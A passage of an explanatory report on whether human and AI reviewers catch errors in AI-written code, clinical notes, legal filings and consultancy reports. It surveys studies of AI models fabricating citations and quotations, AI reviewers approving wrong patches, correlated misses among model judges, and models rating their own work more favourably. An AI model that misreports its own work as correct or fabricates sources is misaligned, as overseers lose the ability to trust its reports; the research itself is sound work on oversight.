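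Neither label experiment rules out that the label helps reviewers detect faults, because Khojah's didn't measure detection and Iannone's had no faulty patches. Testing this would take an experiment that varied the label on a mix of sound and flawed code.

### More code to read

Reviewers' time matters as well as their attitude, and AI has given them more to read. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners for *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, and 78% said the number of pull requests needing review had risen since AI-written ones became common. The review company CodeRabbit sponsored the LeadDev survey that Kerner reported, in which half of respondents said each developer was opening at least 25% more pull requests and 67% said pull requests had become larger. Asked what slows down software delivery most, 45% chose a lack of review capacity, the most common answer. While 38%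 said review had become slower, 25% said it had become faster.

These increases multiply. If each developer opens 25% more pull requests and each pull request is 25% longer, reviewers have 56% more lines to review. They then have to spend more time, read faster or skip some of the code.

The blog Entropic Thoughts, citing a 2010 book, says that a reviewer finds about one defect every ten minutes during the first hour of the day's reviewing, provided they read fewer than about 50 lines in each ten minutes. At 50 lines every ten minutes, the average reference solution in SusVibes, at 175 lines, would take 35 minutes, close to the half hour that Haynes assumed. A reviewer who had to read 56% more in the same time would read 78 lines every ten minutes. The rule is rough and comes from code written by people, so we can't use it to estimate how many more faults that reviewer would miss.

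*Does Order Matter?* (2026) cites studies which found that reviewers pay less attention to the later parts of a change and review large pull requests less effectively. This fits Paul's finding about changes that cover many directories. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) cites research in which 64.7% of pull requests received no comments and 18% received little more than "looks good to me". Some of these may still have been read closely, since a careful reviewer may have nothing to add.

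In the LeadDev survey, 82% of respondents said that developers still review most or all AI-generated code by hand. But 58% said they understand the code's intent but not every detail, and another 11% said they mainly check that it runs and passes its tests. Someone who understands only the intent can confirm that a change matches the request, as the file function did. Only 18% said that reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change will affect the rest of the system. Reviewers would need that context to notice many of the flaws that Chromium OS reviewers missed. CodeRabbit's chief executive told Kerner that people skim because "nobody can read all of that line by line". His company sells a product meant to address this, but the survey answers are consistent with his claim.

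Rahman and colleagues argue that AI moves work from the person who submits a change to the person who reviews it. If a change arrives without an explanation, evidence that it works or someone to look after it, the reviewer has to supply these. The researchers call this missing work "reviewability debt". To protect their time, 67% of respondents said they require an AI-written change to pass its automated tests before they review it, and 57% require a clear description. About half put off reviewing very large changes that the submitter hasn't broken into parts.

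These rules save time, but an AI can satisfy the two most popular ones without writing correct code. It can easily produce a clear description, and it can keep editing until the tests pass. Of the 200 respondents who reported new habits, 125 said they now check more actively, for example by running the code themselves or trying unusual inputs. These checks are more likely to reveal faults, but they take time that many say they don't have.

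Respondents were also less willing to accept AI-written changes that had passed their tests. For a change described as reorganising code without altering what it does, 52% said they would probably accept it without further explanation if a person had written it, compared with 20% if an AI had. For security-sensitive code, the shares were 8% and 5%, so most respondents would want an explanation whoever wrote it. The true effect of authorship may be smaller, because the question about AI always came second and was worded slightly differently.

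Few organisations could tell whether their code reviews are working. Only 22% of respondents to the LeadDev survey said their organisation counts the defects that reach users, and 24% said it keeps no figures on code review.

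## Are AI-written documents and procedures checked any better?

A reviewer can't test a legal brief, a consultant's report or a patient's record by running it, as they could the file function with `../bob/salaries.pdf`. They have to compare each claim with a source, such as the court decision it cites, or with the case it describes, such as the patient. Reading the document isn't enough, because "no known allergies" reads equally well whether or not the patient has allergies.

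Much of the research comes from medicine, where AI now drafts consultation notes and replies to patients for doctors to approve. Doctors seem to miss serious errors in these drafts about as often as programmers miss flaws in code, although the studies differ too much for an exact comparison.

### Replies to patients

At many American clinics, patients can send questions through a website, and an AI drafts a reply that the doctor can edit before sending. Biro and colleagues tested this review in a 2025 simulation, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* and PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* summarise. Twenty primary-care doctors from 13 clinical sites each reviewed 18 drafts, four of which contained planted errors. One draft misspelt the name of a medicine, one gave outdated advice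 on Covid vaccination, one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and only one corrected all four. On average, they missed the errors in about two thirds of the faulty drafts (their false acceptance rate). Seven to nine doctors (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unchanged, so at least four of those who missed the error must have edited the draft without correcting it. An organisation therefore can't treat an edit as proof that someone checked the content.

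Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the 14 sound drafts may have made the doctors less vigilant. But nobody in the experiment answered the messages without AI, so we can't tell how many of these mistakes doctors would have made on their own.

Clinic staff don't use most AI-drafted replies. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gathered 23 studies. In three trials in working clinics, staff initially used 12% to 20% of the drafts, though use later rose to 36% in one trial. In another of the studies, cancer specialists judged that about 7% of GPT-4's replies to 100 invented messages posed a risk of severe harm or death.

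These figures give a rough estimate of how many dangerous replies might reach patients. Suppose 7% of drafts are dangerous, clinicians use 20% of drafts regardless of safety, and they miss the danger in two thirds of the dangerous drafts they use. About 9 in every 1,000 messages would then get a dangerous reply. The true figure would be lower if clinicians mostly discard the dangerous drafts, but they may instead be discarding drafts for length or tone.

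### An encouraging figure from 2016

Other evidence seems to show that review works well. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the clinical note. It reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made with speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%.

The figure comes from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), which studied 217 notes that doctors dictated in 2016. Software transcribed the speech without summarising it, a professional transcriptionist corrected the text, and the doctor reviewed and signed it. Zhou and colleagues compared each version with their own careful transcript of the recording. They counted an error as clinically significant if it could plausibly affect the patient's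 future care, including indirectly through billing or a lawsuit.

| Version of the note | Notes with a significant error | Significant errors in all notes |
|---|---|---|
| Software's transcript | 138 of 217 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 of 217 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the doctor signed | 17 of 217 (7.8%) | 21 |

The transcriptionists fixed most of the errors. They corrected text for a living and could compare it with the recording. The doctors had to rely on memory, and typically signed about a day after the corrected text arrived. The doctors roughly halved the number of remaining errors, which were probably the harder ones to spot. But some doctors can hardly have read their notes. Transcriptionists mark inaudible words with question marks and a blank for the doctor to fill in, and 16 signed notes still contained these marks. In three of them, the missing word was clinically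 significant.

With an AI scribe, the doctor is usually the only reviewer, so the halving is a better guide than the fall from 63.6% to 7.8%. Even the halving may be optimistic, because many of the old software's mistakes were obvious, such as turning "follow up in 3 to 5 d" into "neck veins are evaluated". Modern drafts read fluently, and O'Kane and colleagues warn that a fluent note with a serious error may get less scrutiny than a rough one. Similarly, Atlassian's office workers found fewer faults in a polished proposal.

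A doctor reviewing a scribe's note may also have nothing to compare it with, because only some products keep the recording. O'Kane and colleagues note a preference for automatic deletion where appropriate. Deletion protects the patient's privacy, but it also removes the source a reviewer would need to check what the patient said.

### What clinicians change and what they leave

Clinicians who edit AI-drafted notes often change the clinical content. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared the drafts and final versions of 200 notes edited by 73 clinicians at a Californian medical centre. Of the 713 edited passages, 40% involved changes to tests, procedures or orders, 30% to symptoms, 27% to medicines and 26% to diagnoses. Only 7% involved changes to tone or degree of certainty. Many passages involved several kinds of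 change.

Some edits corrected important details. One clinician changed "Keppra one pump" to "Keppra 500 mg", giving the epilepsy drug a usable dose. Others changed a hospital stay to an emergency department visit, or "due to" to "likely due to". These clinicians were evidently reading for content. But Guo and colleagues selected only notes that someone had edited and didn't check whether the final versions were correct, so their results show which errors clinicians look for but can't show what share they find.

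Clinicians have particular trouble with omissions. According to one set of figures that O'Kane and colleagues cite, AI scribes invented 1.47% of the sentences in their notes and left out 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. Reviewers classed 44% of the inventions and 16.7% of the omissions as major, meaning they could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. So about 0.65% of note sentences were major inventions, and about 0.58% of transcript sentences were major omissions. Since a transcript usually has many more sentences than the note, major omissions are probably more common than major inventions.

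An omission is harder for a doctor to spot than an invented symptom because it leaves nothing in the note to disagree with. A doctor in Zhou's study dictated a list of allergies to three drugs and yellow dye, and the software wrote only "Allergies: Yellow dye". The shortened list looks complete, like code with a missing check. To notice the problem, a reader has to remember the three drug allergies, consult the patient's chart or listen to the recording.

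Zhou's data offer some support for this explanation. The signed notes had 4.7% as many missing-word errors as the software's transcripts, but only 2.1% as many nonsensical substitutions. Most of these errors were trivial, so this pattern may not hold for dangerous ones.

Doctors also leave things out when they write notes themselves. O'Kane and colleagues cite a direct comparison in which AI summaries omitted less than clinicians' summaries but included more made-up information and unnecessary detail. An AI draft with gaps could still be more complete than the note a hurried doctor would have written.

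### Citations that nobody opened

Discovering that a cited court case doesn't exist takes no expertise. In 2023, a Manhattan judge punished two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free tool from the non-profit Free Law Project that compares citations with more than 18 million in its collection. A lawyer could paste in each citation and see whether the case is there.

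Lawyers still cite invented cases in court filings. Researcher Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions about AI-fabricated material had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people representing themselves, but Hicks reports that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

The number of new cases is falling. Charlotin recorded 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By late November he had found 117 in the fourth, a pace of about 200 for the quarter, although he may add more later. He attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools. If he is right, the share of wrong filings has fallen, but lawyers may not be checking any more carefully.

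Charlotin thinks there are not many cases, all things considered. His database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so it can't show how many fabrications go unnoticed. Courts may also catch more than most readers would, since the opposing side has a strong reason to look up every citation.

Scientific papers rarely face an opponent of that kind. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 contained 146,932 references to works that don't exist. Journals and the moderators of preprint sites, where researchers post papers before peer review, caught only a fraction of them.

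Checking that a source exists doesn't show that a document describes it accurately. In January 2026, the defendants in a Delaware case told the court that the other side's brief contained invented quotations and legal claims. The lawyer who filed the brief admitted using AI without verifying the citations and filed a correction the next day. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the correction removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. A reader who only looked up the case names would have missed the errors in both versions.

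### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the computer system it uses to enforce conditions on welfare payments. The department published the 237-page report in July 2025. The report cost about US$290,000, according to Paoli's *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (2025). In August, a journalist asked the department about four of the report's sources. The journalist's message, which gives these details, is in the department's *Documents released under FOI* (2025).

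| Work the report cited | What a reader would find by looking it up |
|---|---|
| A book by Lisa Burton Crawford on administrative justice in the welfare state, cited on five pages | No such book |
| A second book by Burton Crawford, on administrative discretion | No such book |
| An article by Carolyn Adams in a law journal | Apparently no such article |
| An article by Terry Carney on automating compliance | A real article with a different title, which the report had used to support an unrelated point about software design |

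The welfare-law researcher Chris Rudge found the errors without looking anything up. He read that Burton Crawford, a professor of constitutional law at his own university, had written a book far outside her field, and he "instantaneously knew" that something was wrong. Most readers lack that knowledge, but they could have searched a library catalogue and found that two of the cited books were missing, and probably one of the articles too. They would have had to read Carney's article to find that the report had misused it.

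The mistakes came from a step few people would think to check. In a letter to Australia's Department of Finance, Deloitte (2025) explained that its staff had used AI tools after finishing the review. They gave the tools a complete list of sources and the draft citations, and asked them to "complete and format" the citations to a style guide. They also had AI shorten a summary of a court case, and the published report contained an invented quotation from the judge. Staff had been trained to check AI output against sources. Deloitte said its reviewers had corrected some errors but not all.

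An AI asked only to tidy a document can change its substance, and a reviewer's approval covers just the version they saw. Someone who had verified every citation before the AI tidied the document would have to verify them again afterwards.

The department asked for the final instalment of A$97,587 back, and Deloitte agreed to a partial refund. The department warned that the errors risked undermining the substance and credibility of the analysis, but Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not affect the report's findings. This is plausible for findings based on Deloitte's examination of the computer code, since a nonexistent law book can't change how the code works. But if Deloitte could remove a source without changing a conclusion, the conclusion had never depended on that source. Readers who couldn't inspect the code had relied on footnotes that were little help in judging how well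 founded the report was.

*A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...* (Hale, June 2026) describes a problem similar to Deloitte's at another large consultancy.

### Instructions that read well without a condition

Unlike a legal brief, a procedure can be tested by carrying it out, much as code can be tested by running it. But reviewers often approve procedures after only reading them. O'Kane and colleagues found limited evidence on AI-written instructions for dental patients after treatment. They cite a content validity of 65.6%, based on experts' ratings of whether the material is suitable for its purpose. This score measures the quality of the text, not how many faulty instructions a dentist would approve, which would take an experiment like Biro's to find out.

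In one of Zhou's examples, a doctor dictated an order for the opioid painkiller oxycodone, "5 mg oral q4h PRN for pain", which means every four hours *as needed*. The software dropped "PRN", the transcriptionist didn't restore it, and the doctor signed the note. The signed order was for an opioid six times a day, whether or not the patient was in pain.

The shortened order is still a complete instruction, with a drug, a dose, a frequency and a purpose, and if anything it looks more definite than the original. A missing dose would have been obvious, but a sentence usually still reads well without its condition. A sentence with a wrong number can also read well. O'Kane and colleagues mention a transcription tool that changed the time a patient should wear an orthodontic facemask from at least 16 hours a day to at least ten minutes. A patient might not notice that error, though an orthodontist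 probably would.

Steps in the wrong order can be just as hard to spot. A made-up laboratory procedure might read, "Measure 100 ml of concentrated sulphuric acid into a beaker. Slowly add 900 ml of water, stirring throughout." The first water to reach the concentrated acid can boil and spray acid out of the beaker, so a chemist would add the acid to the water instead. But the quantities are sensible, and "slowly" makes the procedure sound careful. Both versions use the same materials and equipment, so a reviewer who checks only those would approve either.

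A trial run finds some of these faults. Suppose the procedure for a departing employee does include changing the shared payroll password, but only after closing the employee's email account. If the payroll system sends its password-reset link to that account, nobody can finish the procedure. Someone trying it out would discover this within minutes. But if they tried it on an employee who had never had access to payroll, they might skip that step, and the procedure would seem to work. Like a functional test, a trial run covers only the situation that someone thought to try. It can also be dangerous. Nobody should test the acid procedure with real acid, and rehearsing it with water would not reveal the fault.

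### Which check finds which error?

Hicks sorts AI's legal mistakes by how a reviewer can catch them. Looking up a citation exposes a fake case, but only a careful reading shows that a real case doesn't support the point. A *citator*, a service that tracks how later courts treated a decision, shows whether another court has overturned a case. Noticing a damaging concession takes a lawyer who knows the client. Mistakes in other documents and in procedures can be sorted the same way.

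| Check | Errors it can find | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Look up and read the source | Invented books and cases, false quotations, outdated vaccination advice | A relevant fact or argument that the document leaves out |
| Compare with the case, using a recording, a chart or the person | Missing allergies, a lost "as needed", invented symptoms | Bad advice that the note records accurately |
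| Carry out a trial run | Steps that block later steps, missing tools or access | Conditions that happened to hold during the trial, rare hazards |
| Apply specialist knowledge | Ketoacidosis mistaken for a stomach bug, water added to acid, a harmful legal concession | Believable details about a particular patient or source |

Almost anyone can look up a source, and software can confirm that it exists. Reviewers can compare a document with the case only if someone has kept the recording or can still ask the patient. Specialists are scarcer, and they don't always use what they know. The 20 doctors in Biro's study had the training to recognise ketoacidosis, but 15 missed it. It might help if doctors read the patient's message and decided how urgent it was before opening the draft, so they could compare their own answer with the AI's. That would take up some of the time the draft was supposed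 to save.

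## Can another AI catch what people miss?

An AI reviewer is a model that reads a request and the change someone made in response, usually along with some of the surrounding project. It returns a verdict and a list of findings, which are possible problems with the change. Some reviewers can also run code, so they could test the file function by requesting `../bob/salaries.pdf`. A team can let the verdict block a change automatically, or give the findings to a person who decides.

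### An early critic and its inventions

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) described CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to criticise code written by ChatGPT. To get code with known faults, OpenAI paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and describe each one. The programmers then rated critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI trained the model to write critiques that earned high ratings.

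CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than programmers whom OpenAI paid to review the code. Those reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each answer. McAleese and colleagues think the reviewers caught fewer bugs mainly because they made fewer comments, and secondarily because they lacked some knowledge, for example of particular libraries. They add that better human reviewers surely exist.

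One of their examples is the file task from Perry's experiment, where a participant accepted a check that the path starts with "/safedir". ChatGPT had written the same kind of check, and CriticGPT correctly pointed out that symbolic links and similarly named folders would get past it. It suggested the Python function `commonpath`, which compares whole folder names. That would block the similarly named folders, but the function looks only at the text of a path, so symbolic links would still get past unless the program resolved them first.

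CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. Its longer critiques caught more real bugs but contained more invented ones. Some reviewers started from CriticGPT's critique and could delete, edit or add comments. Their reviews were more complete than those of people working alone, and contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's critiques. But their reviews were no more complete than CriticGPT's, so people helped mainly by removing bad findings, not by noticing what the model had missed. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* cites a less encouraging result, in which reviewers with AI help raised more minor problems but no more serious ones.

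### How many wrong patches does an AI reviewer approve?

CriticGPT judged short pieces of code and gave no verdict that could block a change. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested AI reviewers that do give such verdicts. The study used 90 patches that AI agents had written for Django. All 90 passed the benchmark's ordinary tests, but 55 were counted as wrong, mostly because they failed a stricter set of tests called SWE-ABS. Three Claude 5.5 models (Opus, Sonnet and Haiku) reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work a model does before answering. This produced 810 reviews.

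The reviewer received the original bug report and a copy of the project with the patch applied. It could read files, run commands and write its own tests, but it had no internet access and couldn't see the official repair or the tests used for scoring. It was told to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered, not for style.

Of the Django patches that pass the ordinary tests, 16.7% fail the stricter ones. The fifth column of the table uses this share as *w* in the formula for wrong approvals.

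| Model | Effort | Wrong patches accepted, of 55 | Correct patches rejected, of 35 | Share of approvals that are wrong | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | Low | 37 (67%) | 2 (6%) | 12.5% | 4.4 cents |
| Opus | Medium | 26 (47%) | 2 (6%) | 9.1% | 9.5 cents |
| Opus | High | 25 (45%) | 2 (6%) | 8.8% | 12.0 cents |
| Sonnet | Low | 36 (65%) | 2 (6%) | 12.2% | 2.3 cents |
| Sonnet | Medium | 33 (60%) | 3 (9%) | 11.6% | 2.7 cents |
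| Sonnet | High | 27 (49%) | 3 (9%) | 9.7% | 4.7 cents |
| Haiku | Low | 43 (78%) | 2 (6%) | 14.3% | 0.2 cents |
| Haiku | Medium | 35 (64%) | 7 (20%) | 13.8% | 0.4 cents |
| Haiku | High | 28 (51%) | 4 (11%) | 10.3% | 0.8 cents |

Without a reviewer, 16.7% of the accepted patches would be wrong. With Opus at high effort as the reviewer, that falls to 8.8%. Out of 1,000 patches, it would stop about 91 of the 167 wrong ones and let 76 through, and it would also reject about 48 correct ones. The reviews would cost about $120, which many teams would find worth paying, but a team that relied on the AI's approval alone would still merge a wrong patch about once in every eleven approvals.

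More effort helped Opus catch wrong patches, but nearly all of the gain came between low and medium. At high effort, it caught 13 wrong patches that it had accepted at low effort, and missed only one that it had caught at low effort. Some low-effort approvals were hardly reviews, because Opus accepted 18 patches without using its reasoning step, and six of those were wrong. Haiku and Sonnet still caught clearly more at high effort than at medium, but their tests, unlike the Opus tests, did not follow a plan registered in advance.

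Across all settings, the models accepted wrong patches 290 times, and in 111 of those reviews the written feedback described the defect that made the patch wrong. A person who read the feedback on approved patches could therefore have caught some of these defects, although reading it would reduce the time saved.

### Were the wrong patches really wrong?

The stricter tests derive from the official repair, so they can demand behaviour that the bug report never mentioned. Shen and colleagues had an AI model judge whether each report required what the failing test checked. Of the 55 wrong patches, the model classified 6 as failing a test of required behaviour, 32 as failing a test of behaviour that the report did not require, and 14 as unclear. (The other three failed no test, but the researchers had found an input that the official repair handles and the patch does not.) With all 55 included,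 statistical tests supported the conclusion that high effort accepts fewer wrong patches than low effort for Opus and Haiku. They supported the conclusion that medium effort is nearly as good as high only for Opus. Without the 32 patches that failed tests of behaviour not required by the report, neither conclusion has statistical support for any model, partly because only 23 wrong patches remain.

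This makes the 45% look too high. Opus at high effort accepted 8 of those 23, or 35%. But if the other 32 patches were correct, Opus was wrong to reject 15 of them, and its false rejection rate rises from 6% to 25%. Its approval then multiplies the odds of a fault by 0.47, compared with 0.48 under the published labels, so approval roughly halves the odds either way. However, fewer than 16.7% of the submitted patches would have been wrong to begin with.

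Other choices affect the figures more. After the reviews, the researchers rechecked all 90 labels and changed 11. Under the original labels, Opus at high effort accepted 55% of wrong patches and rejected 17% of correct ones, so 11.7% of its approvals would be wrong. Opus itself judged the bug reports, and nobody checked its judgements. Shen develops Trust My Bot, a tool with this kind of review step, and Zhang belongs to the same project, though their conclusion that no setting is a strong safeguard does little to promote the tool.

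Opus may also have memorized some of the answers. Given only the bug reports, it reproduced 67% of the lines that were in the official repairs but not in the reports. Oddly, at high effort it accepted 57% of wrong patches where it had memorized the whole repair, compared with 31% where it had memorized part of it. Perhaps it accepted patches that resembled the repair it had memorized, but the patches in the first group may also have been harder to judge.

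Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, found the same difficulty with missing requirements. A small Claude model wrote short Python functions, and a GPT model, using an auditing system Dong built, read those that passed the visible tests. One reading flagged 10.7% of the functions that failed hidden tests. After Dong added readings by other models, 57 of the 110 faulty functions were still unflagged. Two AI raters agreed that for 44 of those 57, the written specification didn't settle what the function should have done.

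An AI reviewing the file function would have the same problem as a human reviewer, because the request never said that other folders were off limits. It could guess that requirement from experience, but someone who knows what the program is for would have to supply a less familiar one. Telling the reviewer where to look can also help. When Dong added one sentence asking the auditor to find what the visible tests didn't cover, it flagged 25 of 56 faulty functions in one reading instead of 10. It also flagged more of the correct functions, by 12.5 percentage points, though that increase could be due to chance. Braz's human reviewers also found far more after a one-sentence instruction.

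### When two reviewers miss the same faults

If one AI reviewer misses many faults, a team might add another. Suppose each misses 30% of wrong artifacts. If their misses are independent, both miss 30% of 30%, which is 9%. If they miss exactly the same artifacts, both miss 30%, and the second reviewer adds nothing. Between those extremes, the share that both miss is

*m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*),

where *m* is the share each one misses and *r* is the correlation between their misses, from 0 for independent misses to 1 for identical ones.

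*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this correlation for nine models from seven families. The models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and each was wrong on 28% to 36% of 1,000 items. The average correlation was 0.39. With *m* at 30%, two such reviewers would both miss about 17%, almost twice the 9% expected if their errors were independent. By a standard formula, nine votes with that correlation carry as much information as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items and the best single model on 71.8%. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. The items were not code, and the "right" answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings.

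Other studies have also found that models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, so they may not be better at catching each other's mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

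A common remedy is to use a reviewer from a different company. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 models, reading each one's judgement of true and false claims from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation *r* from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the judgements, that share rose slightly. The formula shows why accuracy can matter more than a lower correlation. If two reviewers each miss 30%, lowering *r* from 0.36 to 0.26 cuts the joint misses from 16.6% to 14.5%. Keeping *r* at 0.36 but replacing one reviewer with another that misses 20% cuts them to 12.6%.

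In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment. They had AI agents write the same missile-launch decision program in three programming languages, kept the 48 versions that passed an initial screening, and ran each on a million random inputs. At least two versions failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if failures were independent. Many versions made the same geometrical mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they used the circle that passes through all three, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. An AI reviewer that works out the answer itself could make the same mistake and approve the program because the two answers match.

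Redundancy still helped Ron's programs. When three versions voted on each input, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, mostly because other versions outvoted one that failed on 10,469 inputs. The other 47 versions averaged about 173 failures each, and 27 of them never failed.

Asking the same reviewer again has a similar limit. If Dong's readings had been independent, each with a 10.7% chance of flagging a faulty function, eight readings would have flagged about 60% of the faulty functions. They flagged 30%, along with 16% of the correct ones. Passing all eight readings therefore lowered the odds that a function was faulty by only about 17%.

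Combining an AI with a different kind of check worked much better. Dong gave 140 data sets with planted faults to an AI auditor and to an ordinary program that compared the data with its documentation. The program flagged 92 and the AI 65, and together they flagged 112. If the two had missed faults independently, about 26 data sets would have gone unflagged, and 28 did. In another test, a program that traced every number in a report to its source caught all 49 reports whose numbers disagreed with their sources. It caught none of the 25 in which the same wrong result appeared in the report, the results file and the log. The AI flagged 23 of those 25.

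### Can a model review its own work?

The most convenient reviewer is often the model that wrote the code, in the same conversation. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked models to write patches and then rate how likely they were to be correct. In a fresh conversation, the ratings separated patches that passed their tests from those that failed almost perfectly. A randomly chosen working patch got a higher rating than a failing one about 99% of the time. That fell to 92% when the model rated its patch in a follow-up message and to 89% when it did so in the same response. In the case they plotted in detail, the ratings rose mainly for wrong patches. (The failing patches here failed ordinary tests, so they were probably easier to recognise than Shen's, which had all passed such tests.)

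Telling a model in words that it had written the patch made little difference in Khullar's experiments. But *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that, in a different judging task, all ten models gave higher scores to work labelled as their own than to work labelled as another's. Without labels, the models' preference for their own work mostly disappeared once the researchers excluded two models that could hardly tell good work from bad. A team can avoid both effects by starting a new conversation and not naming the author.

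A fresh start doesn't remove the model's blind spots, but self-review can still be useful. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two models write solutions to 116 competition problems. A reviewer then read each solution without running it and returned a final version. The table shows the share of final programs that passed hidden tests.

| Author | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
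|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 repaired 21 programs and broke 6 when it reviewed its own work, but repaired 3 and broke 13 when it reviewed Claude's. Xiang and colleagues recommend using Claude to review GPT-5.5's work. Judging by their figures, it would be simpler to use Claude alone, which did slightly better than GPT-5.5 with Claude's review and cost about half as much (23 cents per problem against 44). As the reviewer, Claude may mostly have been solving the problems again, in which case the gain came from using a stronger model rather than from a second opinion.

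Dong also compared reviewers from different companies. A stronger Claude model blocked only 3.6% of the faulty functions that the small Claude model had written, and 3.3% of the correct ones, so its approval was almost no evidence that a function was correct. It had reported problems in 59% of the faulty functions and 34% of the correct ones, but graded most of these problems as advisory. As with Shen's reviewers, much of what the model noticed didn't affect its verdict. The two companies' models also ran with different settings, so this isn't a clean test of whether models are more lenient toward code written by related models.

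Some evidence supports having work reviewed by both the model that wrote it and a different model. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts that a model had written. One review by that model and one by a different model together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the original model. But two reviews by the different model did about as well as one from each, so the different model may have been the better reviewer. The evidence is also weak because Song could not verify the records of the original model's reviews.

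### Finding flaws and ruling them out

AI systems have found many real vulnerabilities in widely used software, including some that people had overlooked for years. This is compatible with a reviewer approving 45% of wrong patches, because success is measured differently in the two tasks. A search for vulnerabilities succeeds whenever it finds one. If a project has 100 and an AI finds 30, its owners can repair 30 flaws they didn't know about. But the number found doesn't show how many were missed, and approving the code after those repairs would mean accepting the other 70.

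A rejection is also easier to check than an approval, because it usually comes with a test that anyone can repeat and an approval does not. Of the 232 reviews in which Shen's models rejected a patch, 216 included a specific input and its result, or a command the reviewer had run and what happened. Repeating the test shows whether the problem is real, so invented problems take time to rule out but need not mislead anyone.

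CriticGPT helped people decide which answers to check again. OpenAI ran it on ChatGPT training answers that a first person had rated "flawless", most of which were not code. Where it reported a problem, a second person who saw the critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases, compared with 6% for second readers who saw no critiques. The critiques may have persuaded some readers, but CriticGPT probably also picked out the answers most worth rereading. Answers it did not flag could still have had flaws.

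The difference persists even with a much better reviewer. Suppose a change contains three flaws and the reviewer has an independent 70% chance of catching each one. It will find at least one flaw 97% of the time, so it will almost always reject the change, but it will find all three only 34% of the time. If the author fixes only the reported flaws and resubmits the change, it will usually still contain at least one flaw that this reviewer has already missed.

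## What can tests and proofs establish?

When a human or AI reviewer approves the file function after reading it, everyone else has to trust that reviewer's judgement. Anyone can repeat a test, but a passing test is evidence only about the inputs it used. Other methods cover more inputs, and a formal proof can cover all of them, though someone still has to decide what the program must do.

### From examples to rules

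The test that came with the file function is an *example test*, which compares the result for one chosen input with the expected answer. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues point out that a developer who doesn't think to test an unusual case probably didn't consider it when writing the code either. The tests therefore tend to miss the same cases as the program.

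A *property-based test* states a rule that should hold for every input of some kind, and a tool then generates inputs in search of one that breaks it. For the file function, the rule is that no file name may lead outside the user's folder. Suppose the programmer has moved the lines that build the path into a function called `file_path`. With the Python tool Hypothesis, the test could look like this:

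```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

ALICE = (USER_FILES / "alice").resolve()
pieces = st.sampled_from(["..", ".", "", "bob", "report.pdf"])
names = st.lists(pieces).map("/".join)

@given(names)
def test_never_leaves_folder(name):
    try:
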